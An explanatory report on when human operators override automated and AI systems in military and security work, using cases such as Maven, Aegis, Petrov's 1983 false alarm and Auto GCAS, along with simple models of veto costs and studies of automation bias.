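# Human override of AI systems in security and military settings: trust, oversight and responsibility

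## What does it mean to override an AI system in military and security work?

An override is a human act that stops, reverses or replaces what an automated system recommends or is doing. Armed forces, police and security staff use software that flags weapons, ranks targets and in some cases fires, and they rely on people to catch its errors. An override can be as simple as cancelling an alert. On 20 October 2025, a camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, issued an alert for a possible gun. The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) puts the alert at 7:04 p.m. Three safety officials looked at it and had cancelled it by 7:06.

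Under the schools' procedure, a cancelled alert requires no further action. But the detection software, Omnilert, also notifies principals and other staff for their information, and Kenwood's principal did not immediately realise that the reviewers had cancelled this alert, a schools spokesperson said in a story carried by ABC17 News. At 7:17 she reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, and police found a Doritos bag. A student, Taki Allen, told The Baltimore Banner that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him.

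An override has to reach everyone who is acting on the machine's first output. At Kenwood, the reviewers overrode the machine correctly and quickly, but the principal did not find out in time for it to help Allen.

### Types of system

Omnilert is a decision-support system: software that analyses data and recommends an action which a person must approve. The best-documented military example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense and which Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, puts in the same class. The fullest public account of its workings is the Washington think tank CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

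Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts check the labels. A user can then select a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it by constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. A large language model, at first Anthropic's Claude, answers questions in plain English and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. It can also draw up target lists and order them by strategic importance, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

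Maven has spread fast. In *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in May that Maven had more than 50,000 users and that it and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran. He also credited them with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and the time needed to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours. These are presumably different measurements, but he explained neither. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that a licence that took effect on 1 October 2026 opened Maven to every Marine Corps command. The Pentagon now also uses it for supply and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

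A supervised weapon can fire without a human command, but a person watches it and can stop it. The US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot, both air and missile defence systems, work this way in their most automatic setting. They track aircraft and missiles by radar and launch at any whose tracks match parameters the crew has set. A crew member can halt the engagement (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*). In less automatic settings, they only identify threats and leave the firing to the crew.

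An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An Aegis in its automatic setting also fits that definition, but a crew member has a working means to halt it. A clearer current example is the loitering weapon, which circles over an area, searches for targets and destroys itself in the attack. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, places it at the end of a long line of guided bombs. People choose the types of target and the search area before launch. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times, however, leaves the final strike decision to an operator.

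People in the field describe these arrangements by the person's place in them. Someone in the loop must approve each action, someone on the loop watches and can stop the action, and someone out of the loop neither approves it nor steps in. The arrangements differ in practice in what happens when the person does nothing. Maven's recommendation stays on the screen unless a user orders a strike, while an Aegis in its automatic setting launches a missile unless someone intervenes.

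It is sometimes safer for a person to stay out of the loop. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and a pilot who corrects it by hand makes a crash more likely. The Navy therefore instructs pilots in its manual to stay "out of the loop" and monitor the launch closely. Kahn uses the case to argue that a human in the loop gives a false sense of security, and notes that the standard in US policy is instead "appropriate levels of human judgment". Her example favors her argument, because a catapult launch is short, physical and much the same every time, while a targeting decision is none of these. But she is right that "in the loop" describes only a person's position, and a person in that position may still lack the time or information to intervene.

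### Forms of override

The easiest way to override an AI system is to refuse its recommendation before anyone has acted on it, because there is nothing to undo. The Kenwood reviewers did this, and a Maven analyst does it by rejecting a label.

Aborting an action under way is harder, because someone must recognise the error while the weapon is in flight. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts how the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy jets over the Red Sea in December 2024. One jet was lost after its crew ejected, and the other missile passed a plane-length or two behind its target. Someone had called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The published findings describe a crew that believed all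 friendly aircraft had landed and was working with identification equipment that had been failing for weeks. They do not blame automatic firing. Word of a possible mistake spread, but nobody responded with an order to stop, and that difficulty would be the same whether a person or a machine had launched the missile.

A change of mode has a broader effect because it alters how the system treats every later case. When a Patriot crew switches from automatic to semiautomatic engagement, the system still identifies and ranks threats, but the crew must fire by hand. Aegis crews can turn separate functions on and off, including one that removes from the display any track that meets preset criteria for a false one, such as radar clutter from weather. This function greatly reduces noise for the crew, but operators cannot reverse a particular removal because the track never appears on the screen. They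 can only switch the function off.

Shutting the system down is the broadest override, and it also stops whatever the system was doing well. It also raises the question of who can turn the system off. NATO bought Maven in 2025, and European officials have worried about depending on an American supplier. Louis Mosley, a vice-president at Palantir, which sells Maven, assured Reuters that customers have full operational control and that neither the company nor the US government can turn the software off remotely, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*.

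Finally, a person may act against the machine's advice. Passenger aircraft show that designers decide in advance whether this override is possible. Kahn and her co-authors explain that Boeing's limits are "soft", meaning that the controls warn a pilot who is about to leave the safe range of flight but let the pilot continue. Airbus builds "hard" limits, which the pilot cannot exceed. Both makers have strong safety records, and both have had crashes partly caused by confusion between crew and automation, so the comparison does not favour either rule. The military equivalent is a crew that fires on a track its system has not marked as hostile. This override needs better evidence than most others because it starts an attack rather than preventing one.

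### From intelligence to strike

In US practice, several people work on a target before anyone attacks it. The military's joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), sets out a six-phase cycle that runs from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the damage, and it allows staff to work on some steps at the same time.

| Step | What happens | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Staff put forward a possible target and open an electronic folder on it | Reject the detection, correct the label or ask for more intelligence |
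| Vetting (optional) | Intelligence agencies check what the target is and what it does | Raise a doubt, which does not bind the commander |
| Validation and legal review | A board checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement | Keep the target off the list, or restrict action against it |
| Approval | The commander decides and assigns forces | Refuse, delay or choose another weapon |
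| Engagement | A crew carries out the attack | Hold fire, or abort if the weapon allows it |

Military lawyers advise on the law and the rules of engagement, but the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* treats targeting as a command function, so the commander decides.

Vetting is optional, although it is the step at which an outsider is most likely to notice that a building is not what the target folder describes. The joint manual reserves it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation or possibly of both civilian and military use. The rationale is that checking every target would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the dangerous cases. This is sensible, but it gives little protection when a site has changed and nobody has noticed, because a commander cannot identify a target as risky if its folder looks ordinary. An unnoticed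 change of this kind was the reported fault behind the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

The full sequence describes deliberate targeting, in which there is time to plan. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear too late for that, and staff may know less about them before the attack. Maven speeds up both by joining the steps in one program. It still passes requests up the chain of command for approval, so people can intervene at the same formal points, but they spend less time at each. Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven in exercises matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that load evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

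AI can change what reviewers check as well as how fast they work. Military Times reports that the language model in Maven also drafts a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who starts from that draft is checking the software's reasoning as well as its choice of target, and may find it harder to work from the evidence itself.

### Errors and trust

Omnilert's maker called the Kenwood alert a "false positive" and said the system had responded as designed, according to Government Technology. A false positive flags something that is not a target or threat, while a false negative misses something that is. A system can produce false positives and still work as designed, because designers who worry more about a missed gun than a false alarm will set it to flag more readily and leave people to sort the alerts.

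How much sorting that leaves depends on the base rate, the share of all cases examined that really are threats. Suppose a radar network follows 10,000 tracks, of which 50 are hostile, a base rate of 0.5%. A classifier catches 95% of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2% of the others. On average it flags 47.5 of the 50 hostile tracks and 199 of the 9,950 others, about 247 in all. The chance that a flagged track is hostile is therefore

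(0.95 × 0.005) / (0.95 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.995) ≈ 0.19.

Only 50 of the 10,000 tracks are hostile, so four in five flags are wrong even though the classifier catches nearly every hostile track and seldom flags a harmless one. If 500 were hostile, about 71% of the same classifier's flags would be right. With only 50, a crew that fired on every flag would attack 199 harmless tracks, while one that refused every flag would be right most of the time but let all 50 hostile tracks through. Neither policy makes sense, because a flagged track is probably harmless but still nearly forty times as likely to be hostile as one picked at random. A flag is a reason to look again, and a good override depends on having other evidence to check, such as a transponder reply or a flight path.

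Overall accuracy figures don't show any of this. A device that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.5% of the original 10,000 tracks, while the classifier in the example is correct on about 98%. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeats, Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures also don't show how many of the errors were false alarms and how many were misses.

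Trust is the belief that a system will perform, and reliance is acting on its output. A crew with no time to check may rely on a system it doubts. Over-trust is trusting a system more than its performance in the situation warrants, and under-trust is trusting it less. Automation bias is following a machine's output, or missing what it did not flag, despite available evidence against it. Kahn and her co-authors call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. In the radar example, a crew makes an error of commission if it fires on a flagged airliner whose transponder is answering correctly, and an error of omission if it ignores an unflagged track that is plainly diving at the ship.

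Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of human judgment even when the machine is at least as accurate. A sound override and one caused by algorithm aversion look the same to an observer, because in both a person rejects the machine's advice. Telling them apart usually takes a record of many cases and their outcomes.

An AI system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so outputs with 90% confidence should be correct nine times in ten. Calibration can also refer to how well a person's trust matches the system's performance, and a poorly calibrated system can make that trust inaccurate. In 2021 an Air Force general described an experimental targeting AI that reported 90% confidence but was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, because its developers had trained it on the wrong data. Even an attentive operator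 who believed those scores would have trusted the system too much.

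## When does an operator's override improve on the machine's decision?

An operator who can stop a machine will sometimes stop it when it is right. Whether the veto is worth having depends on how often that happens, how often the operator catches a real error, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The veto condition

Suppose a decision-support system recommends attacks and an operator can stop them. Let e be the machine's error rate, the share of its recommendations that are wrong. Let h be the chance that the operator stops a wrong recommendation, and f the chance that the operator stops a right one. Let W be the harm from carrying out a wrong recommendation, such as a strike on a family home, and S the harm from stopping a right one, such as a missile launcher getting away.

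If nobody reviews the recommendations, the average loss on each is e × W. With a veto, the errors that the operator misses still cost e × (1 − h) × W, and the right actions that the operator stops add (1 − e) × f × S. The veto therefore reduces the total loss when

e × h × W > (1 − e) × f × S.

Suppose 50 of a machine's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the operator stops 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The operator then prevents 30 wrong actions and blocks 95 right ones, so about three in four vetoes are mistakes. Overall, the vetoes improve on the machine's decisions only if a wrong action does more than 95/30, or about 3.2, times as much harm as a missed right one. They may still be a good idea, since most commanders would presumably consider a bombed home far more than 3.2 times as bad as an escaped launcher.

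The veto stops being the best choice if wrong actions are harmful enough, because the operator still lets 20 of the 50 errors through. Shutting the system off prevents those 20 errors but gives up the 855 right actions that the operator would have allowed, so it is better once a wrong action does more than 855/20, or about 43, times as much harm as a missed right one. At ratios between 3.2 and 43, the veto is better than both leaving the machine alone and turning it off. The table shows how this range changes for other operators working with the same machine.

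| Wrong recommendations stopped (h) | Right recommendations stopped (f) | Veto beats no review if a wrong action costs more than | Shutting the system off beats the veto above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 3.2 times a missed one | 43 times |
| 90% | 10% | 2.1 times | 171 times |
| 60% | 2% | 0.6 times | 47 times |
| 30% | 10% | 6.3 times | 24 times |
| 60% | 30% | 9.5 times | 33 times |
| 20% | 20% | 19 times | 19 times |

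The operator in the last row stops recommendations at random, and there is no cost at which that veto is the best choice.

For a given machine, the lower limit depends only on the ratio of f to h. Catching every error would lower it only from 3.2 to 1.9, while reducing wrong stops can bring it close to zero. Training that simply makes operators more suspicious therefore calls for care, because suspicious operators stop more correct decisions as well as more errors. If h rose from 60% to 80% but f doubled to 20%, the limit would rise to about 4.8.

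The machine's error rate matters just as much. If the machine is wrong only 1% of the time, the original operator's veto helps only if a wrong action is more than 16.5 times as bad as a missed one. The operator may also do worse after an upgrade, because the machine's remaining errors could be on cases that people also find hard. In the radar example, about four in five flags were wrong, so the same operator's veto would help unless missing a hostile track were more than 25 times as bad as firing on a harmless one.

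The condition doesn't account for the staff the review requires or the delay it causes. Applying the condition also means having values for h and f, which armed forces rarely have. If an operator vetoes a strike, nobody may ever find out whether the target was real.

### What experiments have found

Many civilian experiments have measured the performance of both people and machines. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The paper expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances measured in standard deviations.

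People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments show how this happens. The AI was 73% accurate at both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so their changes to the AI's answers introduced more errors than they corrected. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The AI made 27 errors per 100 images, so participants must have corrected at least 17 of them, or 63%, to reach 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine on it. This hypothesis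 fits the veto condition well, because the same skill would raise h and lower f.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, so the second comparison rests on much less evidence. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

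These experiments undermine the assumption that adding a person to a good machine makes its decisions more accurate. An operator who is worse than the machine at judging the same evidence will probably reduce accuracy. But the figures do not settle whether a commander should keep a veto. Most of the participants were not soldiers and, more importantly, a standard accuracy score gives a false alarm and a miss the same weight. An operator who lowers overall accuracy can still be worth having if the few errors they catch would have killed civilians, so the veto has to be justified by the severity of the errors it prevents.

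Giving people and machines separate parts of a task may improve results. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work this way did better, but the analysis describes this finding as exploratory and does not claim that the division caused the improvement.

### Where an operator's edge comes from

Operators improve on the machine's decision most reliably when they have information that it lacks. A crew member who has just heard an airliner's pilot on the radio, for example, has information that a radar classifier does not. An operator who sees only the machine's label and score cannot tell its wrong recommendations from its right ones, so h and f are about equal. Watching the same sensor feed as the machine helps somewhat, because a person may read an image differently, but a cloud that hides a vehicle from the software usually hides it from the analyst too.

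An operator can also do better than the machine in unfamiliar conditions. The machine's tested error rate applies only to conditions like those in the tests, and the operator may notice when conditions differ. But if the operator has no experience of the new conditions either, their advantage is mostly that they know to be careful.

A mistaken veto does less harm when it can be reversed. Stopping a strike on a warehouse may delay it by only a day, because the commander can order it again tomorrow, so even an operator who often vetoes wrongly can improve on the machine's decisions. Stopping an interceptor when a missile is 30 seconds from the ship can't be undone. Operators also need time to check information beyond the machine's output. Without time or a working radio link, they have no real veto.

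Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three people check each recommendation and each catches 90% of errors. If their misses are independent, an error gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If all three rely on the same false premise, such as an old map, they miss the same errors and let through 1 in 10, the same as one reviewer would. Even if only a tenth of each reviewer's misses come from a shared premise and the rest are independent, about 1 error in 93 gets through, more than ten times as many as when all misses are independent.

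Extra reviewers also stop more right recommendations. If each of the three can veto alone and each independently stops 10% of right recommendations, together they stop 27%. With a machine that is wrong 5% of the time and fully independent reviewers, adding the second and third is worthwhile only if a wrong action does at least about 33 times as much harm as missing a right one. If the two newcomers share the first reviewer's false premise, they catch no additional errors, so adding them isn't justified however harmful a wrong action would be.

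According to a CNN report discussed in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), US forces prepared during the war with Iran to board a Chinese ship that they believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered that the intelligence, which an analyst had used AI to produce, was false. CNN's account relies on unnamed sources and does not explain how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. If the account is right, a reviewer who relied on the same intelligence could have checked the boarding plan perfectly and still approved it.

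Independent information helps only if people act on it. In June 1980 a faulty 47-cent chip inserted stray 2s into messages from NORAD, the command that ran US missile warning. Displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed 2 incoming missiles and then 200. Its officers also had a direct feed from satellites and radars, which showed no attack. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what they did on 3 June. About two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD assessed the information as false at 2:40 a.m., but nine minutes later the Pentagon's command centre moved to a more serious level of conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific.

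Starting engines was at least a reversible precaution. The later escalation is harder to defend. When the fault came back on 6 June, Strategic Air Command started its engines again even though it already knew about the problem. According to the reconstruction, procedures built on the assumption that an attack could come at any minute were at fault. The operators had a checklist for responding to an attack but none for handling a display they had reason to doubt.

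### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

The best-known override in military history involved a false missile warning. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow where staff checked alerts from a new satellite network. The system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". He telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction.

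He was right, but he could not have known why. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that the sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to reduce such reflections, but near the autumn equinox it increased them. The system had been in service for about a year at most, and these conditions were unfamiliar.

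Petrov knew that the system was new, that it was reporting only five missiles and that nothing else had confirmed them. He expected a real American attack to be massive, so he inferred from the small number that the alarm was false. The lack of confirmation from ground radar was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the radars would have shown nothing at first in a real attack too. They could detect warheads only once the warheads rose above the horizon, about 15 minutes after the satellites could detect a launch. Petrov once told the Russian news agency TASS that he made his decision after two minutes. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), an openly hostile article from the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, reports that he also gave differing accounts of whether he was allowed to use what colleagues at the monitors told him.

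Petrov's inference from the number of missiles was sensible but fragile. *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* points out that if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have fired by mistake. An American false alarm in November 1979 looked like a massive attack because someone had put a realistic training tape into the warning computer. Petrov's reasoning would have supported that alarm. Officers cancelled it within minutes because they checked the raw satellite data and the radars, and neither showed an attack. The Soviet Union apparently drew a similar lesson after 1983 and added a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a different angle.

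Petrov told the Associated Press that he was "only 50/50" about his decision (Los Angeles Times, *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50*, 2015). At even odds, the veto condition depends only on how W compares with S. If a false confirmation could start a nuclear war, while a mistaken dismissal would delay the leadership's warning by some minutes until the radars picked up the warheads, he was right to report a malfunction without being sure of it.

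Accounts differ on how much depended on Petrov. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russian nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation anyway. According to the PIR Center article, the satellites were still being tested and analysing alerts was not Petrov's job. An alert had also gone automatically to the general staff, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000), so his call added his assessment to the warning but did not block it.

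Petrov's one success provides very little evidence about human vetoes in general. An officer who dismissed every alert would also have been right that night, and one who tossed a coin would have had an even chance. The case provides a single observation bearing on h and none on f, because there was no American attack for Petrov to dismiss wrongly. It is also famous because it went well. Petrov believed that his colleagues, who had trained as professional soldiers, would have passed the alarm on. If he was right, catching the error depended mainly on who was on duty.

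### Auto GCAS: a machine that overrides the pilot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) reverses the usual roles by taking control from the pilot if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), and usually happen because the pilot has become disoriented or has passed out in a hard turn. Engineers had first left the decision with the pilot and fitted six different warning systems to the F-16, but the accident rate did not change, a programme manager told Air Force Magazine. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and alert pilots found early warnings so annoying that some ignored them or switched them off.

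Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a digital map of the terrain. At the last moment, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. In tests, pilots did not want to come within about 1.5 seconds of impact before pulling up themselves. The manager said that the system waits until 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. Koltai, Ho and colleagues put its trigger at the 1.5-second mark in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. On either account, the system does not act before a pilot normally would, so a pilot who has not pulled up by then is probably unaware of the danger or unable to respond.

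It also keeps f very low. The engineers ranked avoiding needless activations above recovering the aircraft, according to the abstract of *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*. Needless activations can lead pilots to switch the system off, which leaves them with no protection. The veto condition doesn't account for this because it treats h as fixed, so on that condition alone the ranking looks excessive. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless pull-up, up to 1,000 needless pull-ups would be acceptable to prevent one crash. The history of the warning systems suggests that pilots would have switched the system off long before the thousandth false alarm.

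The pilot can override the machine in turn, but only in certain ways. The test team at first let pilots overrule the automatic recovery completely, because pilots insisted on final authority, but flight tests in 1998 changed the team's mind. The test director says in *Ground Collision Avoidance System* that an override of 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The team therefore locked out the pilot's roll and yaw controls during a recovery but let the pilot pull up harder. The first pilot the system saved pulled up harder and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the software would have alone. Pilots can still disconnect the system with a switch on the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force, which would be useful if the terrain map were wrong.

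Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the collision-avoidance system with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s as of about 2019. But the task suits a machine unusually well. The ground does not move and is not disguised, nearly everyone agrees that hitting it is an error, and a needless pull-up is over in seconds. A system that stopped or started attacks would have none of these advantages.

Even here, the safeguard may change how often pilots need it. Koltai and colleagues studied 15 test pilots who had flown with Auto GCAS, and three said it would change the way they fly. One pilot reported flying lower and feeling more comfortable doing so. The designers expected that the system would have prevented up to 98% of past accidents of this kind, but that figure assumes pilots take the same risks as before.

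## Why do operators trust automated systems too much or too little?

Operators often trust a system too much or too little, though the test pilot who flew lower with Auto GCAS may have been right to trust it. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called the resulting behaviour misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make worse decisions, and disuse is neglecting automation that would help. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without regard for the people who must work with the result. Abuse can lead to misuse or disuse, so an operator may seem careless because the job was badly designed.

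The engineers John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that trust in an automated system should depend on its performance (how well it has done), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it to do). Suppose a radar classifier has an excellent record in the open ocean. Its crew should still trust it less near a busy airport if they know that it sorts tracks by speed and altitude and that its makers designed it for war at sea, even though its record alone would give them no reason for concern.

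### How over-trust develops

After a long run of correct output, an operator comes to believe that checking is unnecessary. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested Autopilot in 2016, weeks before the first fatal US crash involving the system. In an email that Kahn and colleagues quote, he admitted to getting so comfortable that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls. The driver in the fatal crash had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to hold the wheel.

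A run of correct recommendations is weaker evidence of a system's reliability than operators may feel it is. A system that is wrong 2% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of making 50 recommendations without an error (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), and an operator who has just watched such a run cannot tell that system from a perfect one. Operators also count errors that nobody discovers as successes. If a crew attacks the wrong truck and no one inspects the wreck, the crew's trust in the system will probably rise.

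Workload and fading vigilance add to the problem. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive for six more.

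| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 at which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 at which the aid gave a wrong directive | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The last column's figure for wrong directives follows by subtraction from the totals.)

The students without the aid missed hardly any of the six unannounced events, so an hour at the screen had not worn out their attention. They had an event to find every 40 seconds on average, whereas the students with the aid had to find one themselves only about once every 11 minutes, and watching the gauges must have seemed pointless to them most of the time.

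Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) argued that the gap between the two groups was cause for alarm about modern cockpits. But the students did better overall with the aid, which prevented about 11 errors and introduced about six. Like a human veto, the aid was worth having unless each error it introduced did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as each one it prevented.

The students relied on the aid too much, even though they underestimated how reliable it was. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, and they similarly underestimated how often its directives were right. Yet they followed about two thirds of the wrong directives.

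*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) compares two explanations of such behaviour. The first is that people save effort by using the machine's output instead of looking for evidence. The second, which Parasuraman and Manzey set out in 2010, is that over-trust causes both automation bias and complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system that the operator assumes is working. Skitka's results fit the first explanation better, because the students who felt most strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility also followed more of its wrong directives (r = 0.66).

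Students' beliefs about the aid's accuracy may still have played some part, because those who thought it gave more wrong directives followed fewer of them (r = −0.44). But this correlation is hard to interpret, because students who caught more errors would also have known about more of them.

Automation bias can occur without a heavy workload. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found it in people doing a single task, such as reading heart traces or looking for cancer on scans. Parasuraman and Manzey found that the bias tends to grow when a system recommends a specific action rather than supporting the user's own analysis. If that holds for targeting, Maven's ranked list of weapons for a strike is more likely to cause automation bias than the yellow boxes it draws around possible targets.

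### Deference, lost skill and fluent text

People sometimes follow a machine even when they can see evidence that it is wrong. In *Electronic Checklists* (1992), Mosier, Palmer and Degani gave pilots a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not burning, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of pilots with the automated checklist followed the advice, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same error. The automated checklist tripled the error rate, but about a third of the pilots who followed it might have shut down the wrong engine without it.

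Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when an operator never looks at the contrary evidence, and strong automation bias when the operator sees it and defers to the machine. The percentages from the engine fire don't distinguish between the two. The difference matters for overrides because an operator who has not looked may only need time to do so. More time would not help much once an operator has looked and deferred, because that operator already regards the machine as the better judge.

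Experience does not reliably protect people from trusting automation too much. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who flew computerised cockpits and found that the more experienced ones were more prone to errors of omission. In a 2023 mammography experiment, wrong AI recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate.

Institutions can also defer to a machine. In the UK Post Office scandal, a faulty accounting system, which did not use AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. A software fault was the more likely explanation from the start, but as Kahn and colleagues point out, people who accepted the system's figures had to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing.

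Relying on automation can also weaken an operator's skills. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to a person, who then gets little practice and spends the day on tiring monitoring. When the system fails, this person must do the hardest part of the job with skills that have faded. Bainbridge concluded that operators need more training after automation than before, although managers often expect them to need less.

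An operator who has only been monitoring may also have lost track of the situation. Human-factors researchers often cite Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew had to fly by hand. The pilot then has to work out what the aircraft is doing before correcting it. Loss of skill probably increases trust too, because people who doubt their own judgment have more reason to accept the machine's.

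A radar classifier gives a label and perhaps a score, but a language model writes prose, which makes it harder for operators to judge how much to trust the output. A clear and detailed account from a human analyst usually means that the analyst knows the subject, but a language model can write equally well about something its sources barely support.

Suppose an intelligence report states that one source of unknown reliability thinks some trucks may have carried missile parts. A model's summary might read, "Trucks carried missile parts." This leaves out the single source, the source's unknown reliability and the word "may", and a commander who reads only the summary cannot know they are missing. A reviewer who asks the same model to explain itself may get another fluent paragraph. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) note in their study of explainable AI, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*,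 that in earlier experiments explanations could raise trust without reliably improving decisions. Users may take an explanation as a reason to accept the answer when they should use it to test the answer.

### Why a more reliable system's errors can be harder to catch

Suppose checking a recommendation takes one minute. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, an operator who checks every recommendation encounters an error every 20 minutes on average. If it is wrong 0.5% of the time, that rises to every 200 minutes. An operator of the more accurate system gets less practice at recognising errors and finds far fewer of them per hour of checking, so checking less is natural.

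This can cancel out the benefit of a modest improvement. In the earlier veto example, the machine was wrong 5% of the time and the operator caught 60% of its errors, so 20 wrong recommendations in every 1,000 got through. If an upgrade cuts the error rate to 3% but the operator relaxes and catches only 10% of errors, 27 get through. At that level of attention, the error rate would have to fall below about 2.2% for the upgrade to help.

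A large improvement avoids this effect. At an error rate of 0.5%, only five wrong recommendations in 1,000 could get through, even if the operator checked none of them. The effect is therefore no reason to prefer a less accurate system, but a commander cannot assume that an operator who caught 60% of the old system's errors will catch 60% of the new one's.

### How under-trust develops

According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms commonly lead people to neglect automation. They found that designers often balance false alarms against misses without considering how often the event being detected occurs. In the earlier radar example, the classifier wrongly flagged 199 harmless tracks for every 2.5 hostile ones it missed, so a crew would see about 80 false alarms for every miss.

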